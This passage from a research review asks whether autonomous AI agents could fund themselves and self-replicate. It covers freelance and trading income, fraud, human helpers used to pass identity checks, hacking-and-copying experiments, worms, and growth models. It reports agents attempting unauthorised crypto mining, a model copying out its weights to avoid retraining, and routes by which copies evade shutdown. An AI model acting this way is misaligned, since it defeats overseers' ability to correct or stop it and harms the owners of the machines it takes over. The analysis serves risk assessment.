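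In another way the example is too pessimistic, because writing 2,000 blog posts doesn't keep a chip busy for a week. Suppose each post takes 20,000 tokens of reading and 3,000 of writing. Fortune (2026) gives the price of Z.ai's hosted GLM-5.3-Flash as $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. At those prices the batch would cost $9, and the agent would keep about $190 of its $200. But Z.ai or another host could read the agent's requests and close its account. The agent could avoid depending on a model host by running its own model on a chip at $1 an hour, but that would cost $168 a week, which is about $160 more than the hosted model and most of what the agent earns.

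It could save much of that by renting the chip for a few hours at a time. Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent need only be profitable in some narrow kind of work or during some periods. An agent on a forgotten gaming computer would have even lower costs because the owner pays for the electricity, which comes to about $2 a day for a machine drawing 400 watts at 20 cents a kilowatt-hour.

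For simple work, then, inference is cheap enough, and the harder question is whether the income is real and lasts.

### What agents can earn from freelance work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measured how much paid freelance work agents can do. It collected 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on the job site Upwork, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each project came with the brief, the input files and the work a professional had delivered. The typical project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200, though a few large ones raised the average to $632.60. Human evaluators compared each agent's result with the professional's and decided whether a reasonable client would accept it.

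In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded at 2.5 per cent of the projects. These earned $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2 per cent, so they were worth less than the average project. Many failures were basic. Across the agents, 36 per cent of the deliverables were incomplete and 18 per cent had corrupted files.

Scores have risen very fast since then. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, one of the two organisations behind the index, put Claude Fable 5 at 15.8 per cent in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent by November, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra.

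All of these are closed models. If open-weight models lag by five to eight months on long tasks, the best of them should now score between GPT-5.5's 6.3 per cent and Fable 5's 15.8. Results from *DAYJOB*, a set of tests of professional work by Surge AI, a company that sells training data, are consistent with that guess. On finance assignments, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 17 per cent, close to Fable 5's 18.3 but far below Opus 5.5's 42.5. GLM-5.3-Flash, the cheap model from the blogging example, scored 7.3. All the models did poorly on tax work, where the best closed model passed 10.8 per cent of attempts and GLM-5.3 passed 0.4 per cent.

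The Center for AI Safety also capped what each agent could spend on a project, which allows a rough comparison of income with cost. The expected income in the table is the success rate times the average price of $632.60.

| Model | Success rate | Expected income per attempt | Spending cap per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

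None of the three is clearly profitable. The caps overstate the cost, because many projects finished below them, but the income estimates are probably too high as well. If these models also succeed mostly at low-paying projects, as Manus did, the figures in the third column would fall by about half. For Fable 5.2, the same calculation gives $261 an attempt, which would leave a profit even at a cost of $150.

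An open-weight model could make a profit with a much lower success rate because its tokens are cheap. Kimi K3.1 Pro's tokens cost a quarter as much as Fable 5.2's. At a success rate of 8 per cent, it would bring in about $51 per attempt and might well spend less than that.

This calculation assumes that someone hires the agent. Mazeika and colleagues left out work that requires talking to the client, and the freelancers they recruited had already completed 89 jobs on average. A new agent has no record, and if clients reject 92 per cent of what it delivers, it will soon have a terrible one. Platforms will probably remove it before it has done enough jobs for its average earnings to match the calculation.

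An agent could try to deliver only its good work, but it would have to know which work is good. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human evaluators and calibrated it on older models. The judge estimated GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9 per cent, almost three times the true figure. GPT-5.5 had also faked one architectural image with an image generator instead of rendering its own 3D model. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice this. An agent that checked its own work this badly would unknowingly send clients a lot of bad work.

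*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) is an Epoch AI review of the index and two similar benchmarks. It concludes that progress on them should track real usefulness, but that their tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI can do a whole job. An agent that has to pay rent must also find clients and get them to pay, which is a large part of the job.

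### Agents in business

In the longest-running tests with real money, agents run shops. In 2025 Anthropic and the start-up Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. At first it lost money, partly because staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools, in which loss-making weeks largely disappeared. One of the most helpful changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it replied to customers. Adding an AI manager helped little, since the manager ran on the same model and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

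People still stocked the shelves, approved purchases and rescued the agent from bad deals. At one point it accepted a staff member's unsupported claim about a vote and announced that a human colleague was now its chief executive. An agent this easy to persuade would soon lose its money when dealing with strangers.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes within a year. *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) describes one store that had too few signs and price tags and a large stock of candles. At a cafe in Stockholm, the agent ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, then suggested cooking them in an oven, where they would probably have exploded (relayed by Willison). Both accounts come from the first weeks after opening, so they may underrate the agents'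 ability to run a business, but they are better evidence of what happens before a human steps in.

An agent that resells goods online does not have to stock shelves or cook. In simulated second-hand markets, *BazaarBench* (2026) measured average earnings of about $19 per agent per week, which is less than the $24 cost of renting a chip for one day at $1 an hour.

Trading needs no clients and no reputation, but it needs capital. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents, gives the yearly cost of model calls as

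annual cost = D × N × C_req

where D is the number of trading days, N the decisions per day and C_req the cost of each request. With 250 days, 100 decisions a day and one cent a decision, the total is $250. That is a quarter of one per cent of a $100,000 fund but 25 per cent of a $1,000 one, and the agent has to earn it on top of server rent, fees and the losses from trading at slightly worse prices than it expected. Trading is therefore a way for a rich agent to stay rich. A poor one would mostly pay for its own thinking.

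Some agents have made a lot of money by attracting public attention. Qu and colleagues mention Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social-media account and cryptocurrency wallet, which the BBC called a crypto millionaire. They note that most such agents depend on a single source of income, usually launching joke cryptocurrencies, and that one change of platform policy can cut it off. Novelty also wears off, so later chatbots are likely to earn much less.

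### Crime as income

An agent that can't make a profit from honest work may do better from fraud. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $3 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals impersonate a supplier or a manager to trick a company into sending them money. An agent that took 5% of that would have $150 million a year, enough to rent about 5,700 chips around the clock at $3 an hour each, equivalent to about 350 servers of the kind that runs Kimi K3.

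Criminals don't keep everything their victims lose, because banks recover some payments and the people who move the money take a share. Five per cent would also be a very large share for newcomers, who would be competing with established gangs that can use the same models. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, the FBI attributed just over $30 million, or about 1 per cent, of the 2025 email-fraud losses to AI. The FBI thinks its AI figures may be too low because victims often can't tell when AI was used. Most of the $30 million presumably went to people using AI as a tool.

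An agent could turn to crime without being told to. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent rewarded for income will drift towards whatever pays, and some experimental evidence supports this. *MemeEconomy* (2026) had agents compete for votes by choosing memes, some of them harmful. Every model tested chose the harmful ones substantially more often under high pressure, when its survival depended on its earnings. The main cause was the rule that poor earners would be eliminated, rather than the threatening language or the size of the reward. An agent that has to pay its own rent is always subject to that rule. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that a research team affiliated with Alibaba caught an agent attempting to mine cryptocurrency without authorisation during training.

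### Holding money and keeping accounts

Holding money is technically the easiest step for an agent. Whoever has the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet controls the funds, without having to prove their identity. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes wallets with built-in budgeting rules that send a fixed share of each payment to model access and another share to a reserve. Qu and colleagues point to OpenRouter, which resells access to many models and accepts cryptocurrency, and to new payment systems designed for machines.

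The key is also a weakness. An agent on a rented machine has to store the key where the agent can access it, and a host with full control of the machine may be able to find it. A stranger may also be able to persuade the agent to reveal it.

Most customers, however, pay through platforms and banks, which check identity, look for suspicious behaviour and often show a seller's record. The blog samiopenlife, written in the voice of an AI agent, reports that the agent spent $2,370 in 79 days, about $30 a day, and earned $50. All five of its sources of income failed within 40 days. It lost access to three of them because of a key that stopped working, a suspended account and a limit on posting. On the other two it stayed listed or kept bidding, but nobody hired it. This is one anecdote, and a better agent might have done better, but this agent's income would have had to be almost fifty times higher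 to cover its costs.

### Using a person to get past the checks

A willing person can remove several of these obstacles at once. In vesper_finch's *I Let an AI Agent Try to Make Money Autonomously*, the human partner opens the accounts and provides the bank details, while the agent makes all the decisions with a budget of $70. The accounts can then pass identity checks because a real person holds them. A helper with an established freelance profile could also let the agent work under their reputation, until bad work ruined it. Fraud detection is harder to satisfy because banks and platforms also monitor what an account does, though a person can resolve some queries by phone.

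Relying on a helper makes the agent less independent. The money arrives in the helper's account, and the helper can keep it. If the helper watches what the agent does and can cut it off, the agent is supervised. To avoid supervision, it needs a helper who takes a fee without monitoring it, and that fee has to come out of the surplus. The blogging agent, running on its own chip at $1 an hour, could pay a helper at most $4.57 a day. An agent that made thousands from fraud could pay much more, so hired helpers probably suit criminal agents better than honest ones.

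Qu and colleagues describe a platform, RentAHuman, on which agents can already hire people for physical tasks, and they warn that agents could also recruit people for illegal work. A deceived person may believe that the employer is an ordinary remote company, and can still pass an identity check. But that person may ask questions, tell the bank or go to the police, so the agent has to keep finding replacements, each of whom costs money and adds to the risk of discovery.

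### Competition between agents

No helper can protect an agent from other agents doing the same work. If many of them can do a job at a cost of c per attempt and succeed with probability s, competition pushes the price down towards

price = c / s

A job that pays a human $200 today would then pay about $10 if each attempt cost $5 and half succeeded. Cheaper inference would help little, because it lowers everyone's costs and the price falls with them. Customers can also skip the agent and run the same model themselves. The blogging agent already earned only 10 cents a post.

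An unsupervised agent would be at a disadvantage when competing with legitimate companies for work. A legitimate company can run the same model on a cheap hosted service, under its own name, with a stable account and a record of good work. The agent would have to pay extra to replace lost accounts, move between hosts and reward helpers. If these expenses raised its costs by 30 per cent, it would lose money on every job at the competitive price. Its one advantage is that it has no owner who needs to take a profit.

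*CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when agents have to trade with other agents. It simulates a coffee market of two farmers, two roasters and two retailers over 90 days. The model under test ran one roaster with $7,000 in starting cash, while copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 ran the other five firms. A roaster that did nothing lost $2,806.

| Model running the roaster | Average profit | Gross margin | Cost of model calls |
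|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $15,925 | 52% | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $14,369 | 40% | $116 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $3,559 | 28% | $60 |
| Simple fixed rules | $3,163 | 34% | none |
| GLM-5.3 | $2,644 | 23% | $38 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $2,471 | 18% | $2 |

All three open-weight models made simulated profits, and the real cost of their model calls was very small by comparison. But Kimi K3.1 Pro barely beat a fixed-rule program with no AI, and the other two earned less than that program. The order of these four is uncertain, because each model had only three runs and the program's results varied widely. The gap between them and the leading models is much larger. Sugiura and colleagues found that the leaders sold at higher prices, and that Sonnet 5.5 also bought its beans far more cheaply. Weak negotiators therefore earn thin margins when they deal with strong ones, which leaves them little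 to cover a lost account or a bad month.

A new skill can earn an agent good money until many other agents have it, because competition takes time to lower prices. When a model first becomes able to do a job, the price is still what people charge. But open-weight models gain the ability months after closed models, whose customers have had a chance to take the best work by then. The opportunity is larger in niches that companies overlook or avoid, which may be small, odd or illegal.

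Competition also limits how many copies one kind of work can support. If customers spend M dollars a day on that work and each agent costs c dollars a day to run, at most M / c agents can fund themselves from it. A market worth $10,000 a day supports about 400 agents at $24 each, and fewer if other sellers take part of the income. An agent's closest competitors are its own copies, which have the same skills and look for the same jobs. To grow past that limit, the population would have to find new kinds of work or stop paying for compute. Agents on stolen machines don't need income to cover rent, so their number depends on how many machines they can break into and stay on.

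## Copying from machine to machine

An agent on a stolen machine doesn't have to pay for computing, but it must first get a working copy of itself onto that machine. In 2025, researchers still had to give a model access to the computer it would copy itself to. By October 2026, agents in laboratories had broken into their targets without help, moved through four machines in a row and spread through a test network for a week. Most of the targets were easy, though, and in the most criticized experiment, the model in charge stayed on its own server.

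### Weights or instructions

An agent can copy everything it needs to run, or copy only its instructions and memory and keep renting its model from a provider.

A full copy of an agent consists of the weights, the software that runs them, the harness and the prompt. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts only a full copy as self-replication. Once the copy is running, it needs nothing from the original agent or any company. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, compared several ways a language model might reproduce, including copying its weights with small changes and teaching a new model from its own output. Small models could evolve like this, but teaching a successor is still too difficult and expensive for a large one. A model can also copy its weights exactly, but this produces no variation for selection to work on, so a population of exact copies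 adapts only if the agents change themselves or pass on what they learn.

The drawback of a full copy is its size. The table shows how long the transfer takes at full connection speed. One megabyte is a generous allowance for an agent's text files, and 119 gigabytes is the size of a model that agents copied between servers in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

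| What the agent copies | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and memory | 1 MB | Under a second | Under a second |
| 8-billion-parameter model, compressed to 4 bits | 4 GB | 5 minutes | 32 seconds |
| Qwen3.6-27B at 16 bits | 54 GB | 72 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 35 hours | 3.5 hours |

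Defenders can stop a full copy by keeping the intruder out, noticing the transfer, or finding the machine afterwards and wiping it. They have to do this machine by machine, because no company can switch off all the copies at once. Sharing weights privately instead of publishing them would help only a little. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that if a limited group had shared a model's weights, verifying that nobody had copied them further would be extremely difficult.

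An agent that copies only its instructions can move to almost any cheap server in a second, but all its copies stop if the model provider closes the account they share. To avoid this, the copies would need separate accounts, preferably with different companies, and the money to pay for them. Open-weight models weaken the provider's control because several companies may host the same model, so an agent banned by one company can try another.

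The server's owner can also shut such an agent down. *Personality self-replicators* discusses Moltbunker, a proposed service where an agent could run outside any person's direct control. According to the essay, Moltbunker is probably a cryptocurrency scam, but a working service of this kind could plausibly appear within about a year.

### Ability and inclination

Replication experiments can measure whether an agent is able to copy itself or whether it tries to without being told. Most measure ability, using prompts with instructions for the agent to copy itself.

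The evidence on whether models are inclined to copy themselves is harder to interpret. Air and colleagues review a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate themselves. The agents were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to software that manages programs across many servers. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* describes two tests of this kind. In one, the agent has to balance a changing workload, and in the other, an automated process keeps shutting down services to reclaim resources. A human engineer would often start another copy in either situation, so an agent that does so may only be doing its job, even though nobody asked for the copy.

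Other experiments come closer to self-preservation. Air and colleagues cite work by Greenblatt and colleagues, who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80 per cent of trials, compared with 0.5 per cent in the control condition. The effect was large but required a very particular situation. AISI's measure of replication ability rose from 5 to 60 per cent between 2023 and 2025, but there were no spontaneous attempts.

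The operator of an open-weight model can tell it to copy itself in a single sentence. The model may refuse, but not reliably. In experiments by Air and colleagues, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62 per cent of the time on its first target, never on a second and 78 per cent of the time on a third stage. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B never refused. Someone who wants a model to replicate can also start from a version with its refusals removed, so the model's ability to copy itself matters most for deliberate launches.

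### From a borrowed machine to a stolen one

Pan and colleagues ran the easiest version of the test in 2025. They gave an agent running on Qwen2.5-32B direct access to the target machine, and it produced a working copy in 70 per cent of attempts, according to Air and colleagues. Once an agent has access, copying is mostly system administration, such as moving files, installing software and dealing with error messages. The result showed that a model that fits on one data-centre chip can do this work, but not how an agent would get access to a second machine.

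In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark that scores the parts of self-replication separately. Its 86 tasks cover four areas: obtaining resources, getting hold of model weights, installing a copy on new computers, and keeping it running for a long time. They tested five frontier models and found no credible threat of self-replication at that point, though the models succeeded at many of the component tasks and were improving rapidly.

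One of the models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. That measure is lenient, because a model that succeeds on only 7 per cent of attempts would pass it. If replication took four steps, each with a 7 per cent chance of success, an agent with one try at each would complete all four about once in 40,000 times. An agent that noticed its failures and tried again would do far better. The scores for separate tasks therefore gave little idea of how an agent would do on the whole sequence.

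Air and colleagues, most of them from Palisade Research, tested the whole sequence in May 2026. They put an agent on one server and a web application with a security flaw on another. In a single prompt, they told the agent to break into the second server and install a working copy of a model and harness there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

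| Model | Runs | Took full control of the target | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

GPT-5.4 also succeeded in 33 per cent of its runs, but it and Qwen3.6-27B may not be equally capable. With so few runs, the true rate for either could be anywhere from a little over 20 to nearly 50 per cent. The tasks also differed. The open-weight models copied their own weights and handed the second half of the job to a new agent. The closed models worked alone and copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, because they had no access to their own. Their results suggest what an open-weight model of the same ability might do. Such models may already exist, since AISI found GLM-5.2 about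 level with Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks. But GLM-5.2 is larger than any of the four Qwen models, so fewer machines can hold it.

On these targets, the main obstacle came after breaking in. Opus 4.5 took control every time and moved the weights across in 32 of 37 runs, but only six of its copies answered requests. Opus 4.6, released about three months later, produced working copies in 29 of 36 runs. When the open-weight models failed after starting the second agent, it was usually because a transfer timed out or the task outgrew the model's working memory. Air and colleagues did not fine-tune any model or adapt the harness for the task, so someone who did both could probably raise the 33 per cent.

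The researchers then tested whether a copy could make another copy. For Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the success rate was 19 per cent on the first target, 9 per cent on the second and 6 per cent on the third. An agent with one try at each target would get through all three about once in a thousand times. The copies seem to have kept most of their ability, and some of the drop in success may come from the targets, since each had a different flaw.

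Qwen3.6-27B completed a chain of copies across rented servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers gave one prompt to the agent on the first server and did not intervene again. Each copy broke into the next server through a different flaw, installed its own weights there and started the next copy. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and the last copy was still working when the researchers ended the experiment. At a success rate of one third per target, three successes in a row would happen about once in 27 tries, so the experiment shows that such a chain is possible but not that it is likely. Borders did not hinder the agent, but Palisade expects them to cause severe jurisdictional problems for anyone trying to shut such an agent down, The Decoder reports.

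The researchers gave each application a single, fairly easy flaw and none of the protective software that a company would normally run. Each application also held login details for the server it ran on, which real applications rarely do. The prompt named the target, and every target had suitable chips, which few servers on the open internet have. Air and colleagues think that finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

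### A worm that found its own targets

The prototype virus that Clark described in August 2026 had to find out more for itself. Researchers led from the University of Toronto had published it in June, in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026). They wanted a worm (malware that spreads from computer to computer by itself) that could work without advance knowledge of a network's layout, its machines or their flaws. Large models need too much computing power for a worm to carry them, and renting one would tie the worm to a provider, so they used small open-weight models that run on a single graphics chip. They explain at CleverHans Lab that people had dismissed such models as too weak to be a serious threat, and they wanted to know whether that was true.

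The test network had 33 machines, according to The Executive Brief's *Free AI models can now write worms that spread through enterprise networks*. In one run, the worm spread for seven days without human help, first from its starting machine and then from the machines it had taken over. Clark puts the success rate of a full attack at about 37 per cent, which he finds concerning but still low enough to measure improvement in later models.

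A worm can spread despite a low success rate because it can keep trying. If attempts were independent, five would give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. They won't be fully independent, since a machine with no flaw the model can use will probably resist the fifth attempt as well as the first. On a network of varied machines, though, the worm can move on to an easier one.

This result weakens the objection that someone has to point the agent at its target, but only inside a network with a few dozen machines to examine. Searching the whole internet for the few servers with suitable chips is a different problem. According to Scientific American, the researchers did not disclose which model they used. Withholding this is a sensible precaution, but it makes the experiment hard for outsiders to check and means nobody can yet say how the result would change with a newer model.

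### Television boxes and household devices

Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman asked whether a replicator needs such servers. Their October 2026 experiments used much cheaper hardware, and each tested a different part of the problem.

People often fail to get a model running on an unfamiliar device. Zhou and Freeman tested whether Qwen3.5-9B could install another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on nine types of hardware, and it succeeded on eight. The nine included a Mac, a gaming graphics card and a small Nvidia circuit board, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Zhou and Freeman point out that ordinary malware can't work out how to use an unfamiliar device in this way.

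For the experiment with television boxes, the researchers bought 15 Android boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that the boxes cost about $55 apiece. No single box could hold the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so each ran a small piece of it. Together they produced 0.39 tokens a second, or a million tokens in about a month. The experiment shows that such hardware can run a capable model, but it doesn't show that an agent can install itself there, because the researchers divided up the model themselves.

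The replication test used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices on a closed network. The researchers started a worm on one machine and told it to find the others, copy itself to each one and set up a working model there. GLM-5.2 was the only open-weight model to complete the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the fifth. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

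Two features of the design limit the conclusions from those four trials. The simulated devices had an open port that required no login, so the agent had nothing to break into. Anthropic's researchers call the result an upper bound on real-world success, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). GLM-5.2 was also too big for the devices and ran on a separate server throughout. It installed Llama 3.1 8B on each machine rather than copying itself, so switching off that server would have stopped the worm. In this respect, the worm was closer to an agent that copies its instructions and rents its model than to a full replicator.

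Zhou and Freeman's warning about household devices therefore depends on a forecast. They tracked how fast small models had been improving and made what they call a rough estimate that one would match GLM-5.2 on this task by the end of 2026.

They also found a way to improve small models' results without changing their weights. When Qwen3.5-9B failed to set up a model on a device, a fresh copy took over with the previous one's notes on what it had tried and the errors that resulted. The first generation succeeded 45 per cent of the time and later ones between 61 and 84 per cent. Advice from a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, made no difference, apparently because the small model didn't produce useful questions when it got stuck.

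The notes solve part of the problem with exact copies, since they let a population adapt while every model in it stays the same. Because they are text, they add almost nothing to the data an agent has to transfer. But the test covered only the setup step, over six generations, and the later results varied too much to suggest steady improvement. Notes about one kind of television box may be of little use on another kind of device, and a wrong conclusion in the notes would affect every later copy that used them.

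### How far the objections reach

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed" and showed no self-replication, hacking or agency. The researchers' own software launched the agents, their prompts told the agents to spread, and the machines required no password. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and a reporter at The Register raised similar objections.

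Kurtzer is right about hacking, and also about self-replication if the word means that a model copies itself. The earlier experiments address both points, though not on cheap devices. Palisade's agents broke into their targets and copied their own weights, and the Toronto worm also had to find machines it could attack. The flaws in Palisade's targets were deliberate. Agents have since broken into real systems that nobody had prepared for them, including Hugging Face's, but they did not install copies of their models there. No published experiment has yet shown an agent breaking into a well-defended machine and leaving a full copy of itself running on it.

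The point about agency applies to all of these studies, because the researchers always gave the agents the goal of spreading. This is a serious objection to the idea that an agent would start replicating during an ordinary task, but it doesn't apply when an operator wants an agent to replicate.

Large transfers of weights may expose an agent. One of the experts in Live Science also doubted that anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could replicate at present, given the resources it needs. Nearly all machines also lack the resources to run Kimi K3. But a compressed 8-billion-parameter model takes up only about as much data as a two-hour film, and few households monitor their traffic. An internet provider might notice a television box sending that much, since such boxes mostly receive data. In some of Palisade's runs, however, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead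 of sending its own, without any suggestion that it should. A download looks much more ordinary than an upload of that size.

Air and colleagues caution that few exposed machines have suitable chips, but this matters less if a model can run on household devices, many of which are exposed. A network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf once included more than 2 million, mostly cheap television boxes and routers, according to 华尔街见闻. In groups of fifteen, 2 million devices could hold about 133,000 copies of a model like the one in Anthropic's test. However, the fifteen test boxes shared a local network, while hijacked ones would be in different homes with slower connections, so even 0.39 tokens a second may be optimistic. Gaming computers are a more practical target, because a single one can run a compressed 27-billion-parameter model.

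The remaining difficulty is that the models best at replicating are too big for most machines, while the ones that fit are unreliable. It is therefore important to track how much models improve without getting bigger. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B took control of Palisade's first target in 36 per cent of its runs and never left a working copy. Its successor, with the same number of parameters, took control in 81 per cent and left a working copy in four of 31 runs.

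## When copying would outrun removal

Premise 4, that growth can outpace attempts to stop it, depends on how fast an agent copies itself relative to how fast defenders remove the copies. Depending on the speed of removal, an agent that fails at most of its attempts to copy itself can still found a large population, and one that rarely fails can die out.

### Spawning and takedown

Let s be the spawn rate, the average number of working copies that each running copy sets up per day. Let d be the takedown rate, the share of running copies that disappear per day, whether defenders remove them or they crash or run out of money. The number of copies N then changes according to

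dN/dt = (s − d) × N

The population grows if s > d, which is the condition for persistence that Qu and colleagues give.

A population that would double every three days if it never lost a copy has a spawn rate of ln 2 / 3, or 0.231 a day. If copies last ten days on average, the removal rate d is 0.1 a day and the population grows at a net rate of 0.131 a day. If they last four days, d is 0.25 and the population shrinks. The break-even lifetime is 1 / 0.231, or 4.3 days.

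| Day | Copies last 4 days | Copies last 10 days | Copies last 10 days, only 10,000 suitable machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 15 | 75 | 710 | 640 |
| 30 | 57 | 5,100 | 2,700 |
| 60 | 32 | 260,000 | 5,600 |

The last column accounts for the limited number of suitable machines, K. As copies occupy more of these machines, more of each copy's attempts reach machines that already run one, so the effective spawn rate falls to s × (1 − N/K), where N is the number of copies. Growth stops when that rate falls to the removal rate, d, which happens here at about 5,700 copies. In practice growth would slow sooner, because the machines that are easiest to copy onto would be taken first.

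The University of Toronto's worm provides a rough measure of spawn rate, in conditions that favoured it. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* reports that after a week the worm had copied itself to an average of 20 of the 33 machines, which works out at one doubling every 1.6 days. Every target had a planted flaw, and none ran antivirus or firewall software, so d was close to zero. The number of copies rose in a roughly straight line and then flattened, rather than growing exponentially. One possible reason is that all the copies shared a pool of graphics chips, so computing power did not grow in proportion to the number of copies. If that is right, the exponential formula overstates how fast a worm grows when most of the machines it takes over have no useful chips.

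Clearing a machine without fixing the flaw leaves it open to reinfection. *AgentWorm* (2026) models this for malicious instructions that pass from agent to agent. With 5 per cent of infections cleared in each round of contact, the infection settles at about 95 to 97 per cent of agents. On the same figures, defenders would have to clear between two-thirds and four-fifths of infections every round to eliminate it. Fixing the flaw as well does more than clearing alone, because it permanently removes the machine from K.

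The population can also grow when the average takedown rate is higher than the spawn rate. Suppose half the suitable machines belong to companies that remove a copy after two days, and half are neglected machines where a copy lasts 100 days. The two takedown rates average 0.255 a day, above the spawn rate of 0.231. But a new copy placed at random lasts 51 days on average and makes about 12 more copies in that time, so the population would grow. Most of it would soon be on the neglected machines. Good security at large companies protects those companies but does much less to stop copies spreading elsewhere.

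### When a larger group spreads better

The equation assumes that how well an agent spreads doesn't depend on how many other agents there are. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, each attempt to spread succeeds with probability q, a success adds κ agents on average, and the population loses a share μ of its members in the time an attempt takes. If agents work independently, the population grows only if q is greater than μ/κ, whatever its size. If they instead search for a way in together and share what they find, q rises with their number, so a population that would die out when small can grow when large. Ecologists call this pattern a strong Allee effect.

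In Crawley and Tanaka's worked example, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10 per cent of the time and needs 20 per cent to break even. Each doubling of the group makes failure only about 2.4 per cent less likely, but the group still breaks even at about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested only 16 would therefore wrongly conclude that the agents could not sustain themselves.

The threshold depends heavily on the benefit of cooperation. By the same formula, halving the benefit would raise the threshold to about 13,400 agents, and doubling it would lower the threshold to 86. Crawley and Tanaka ignore possible shortages of machines and assume that one success lets every member of the group add copies. They also keep the loss rate constant, though a larger group is probably easier to notice. They do not know whether any current population is near such a threshold. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents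 at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for teams on hacking-related tasks only go up to 16 agents.

Few operators of open-weight models could launch hundreds of capable agents together, so a population that depends on cooperation would usually start below the threshold size it needs to sustain itself. To reach that size, agents from different operators would have to find each other. Defenders would not have to find every copy, because once they had pushed the population below the threshold, it would shrink without further effort.

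### METR's analysis of rogue replication

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, METR, 2024) sets out the whole sequence. A developer publishes a capable model's weights or someone steals them, and some copies end up running as agents that no one controls. The agents earn money, for example by taking a share of the email-fraud market, and spend it on chips to run more agents. To avoid shutdown, they spread across many hidden clusters and use the same anonymity tools as human criminals, so the authorities would have to find the clusters one by one.

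The METR researchers found no decisive barrier to the population of agents growing large. Obstacles such as wary chip sellers would slow the agents and cost them money, but the agents could seemingly get around each one. The three researchers disagreed about whether the population would exceed 10,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips). At $3 an hour each, that many chips would cost $263 million a year, or almost 9 per cent of the email-fraud losses that the FBI recorded in 2025. A seller of that many chips would also have good reason to check who the customer is. 10,000 therefore looks high for a population funded by only one kind of fraud, though not for one that also steals computing power.

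METR nevertheless gave the threat lower priority in its testing, because agents that can only earn money and copy themselves would need considerably more ability or resources to cause a catastrophe. METR could set that priority and still think a population of such agents could exist.

The evidence for the early steps has grown stronger since 2024. An operator can now download a model that breaks into a prepared server and installs itself there. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) estimated that autonomous replication would require the ability to do tasks that take a person weeks, when GPT-5 could manage tasks of a little over two hours. That requirement now looks too high for copying, since Qwen3.6-27B passed through servers in four countries in less than three hours, though it may be about right for surviving months of pursuit. Income also matters less than in METR's account, because the Toronto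 worm ran on its victims' chips. As models become more efficient, 10,000 H100-equivalents can run more agents, or better ones, than they could in 2024.

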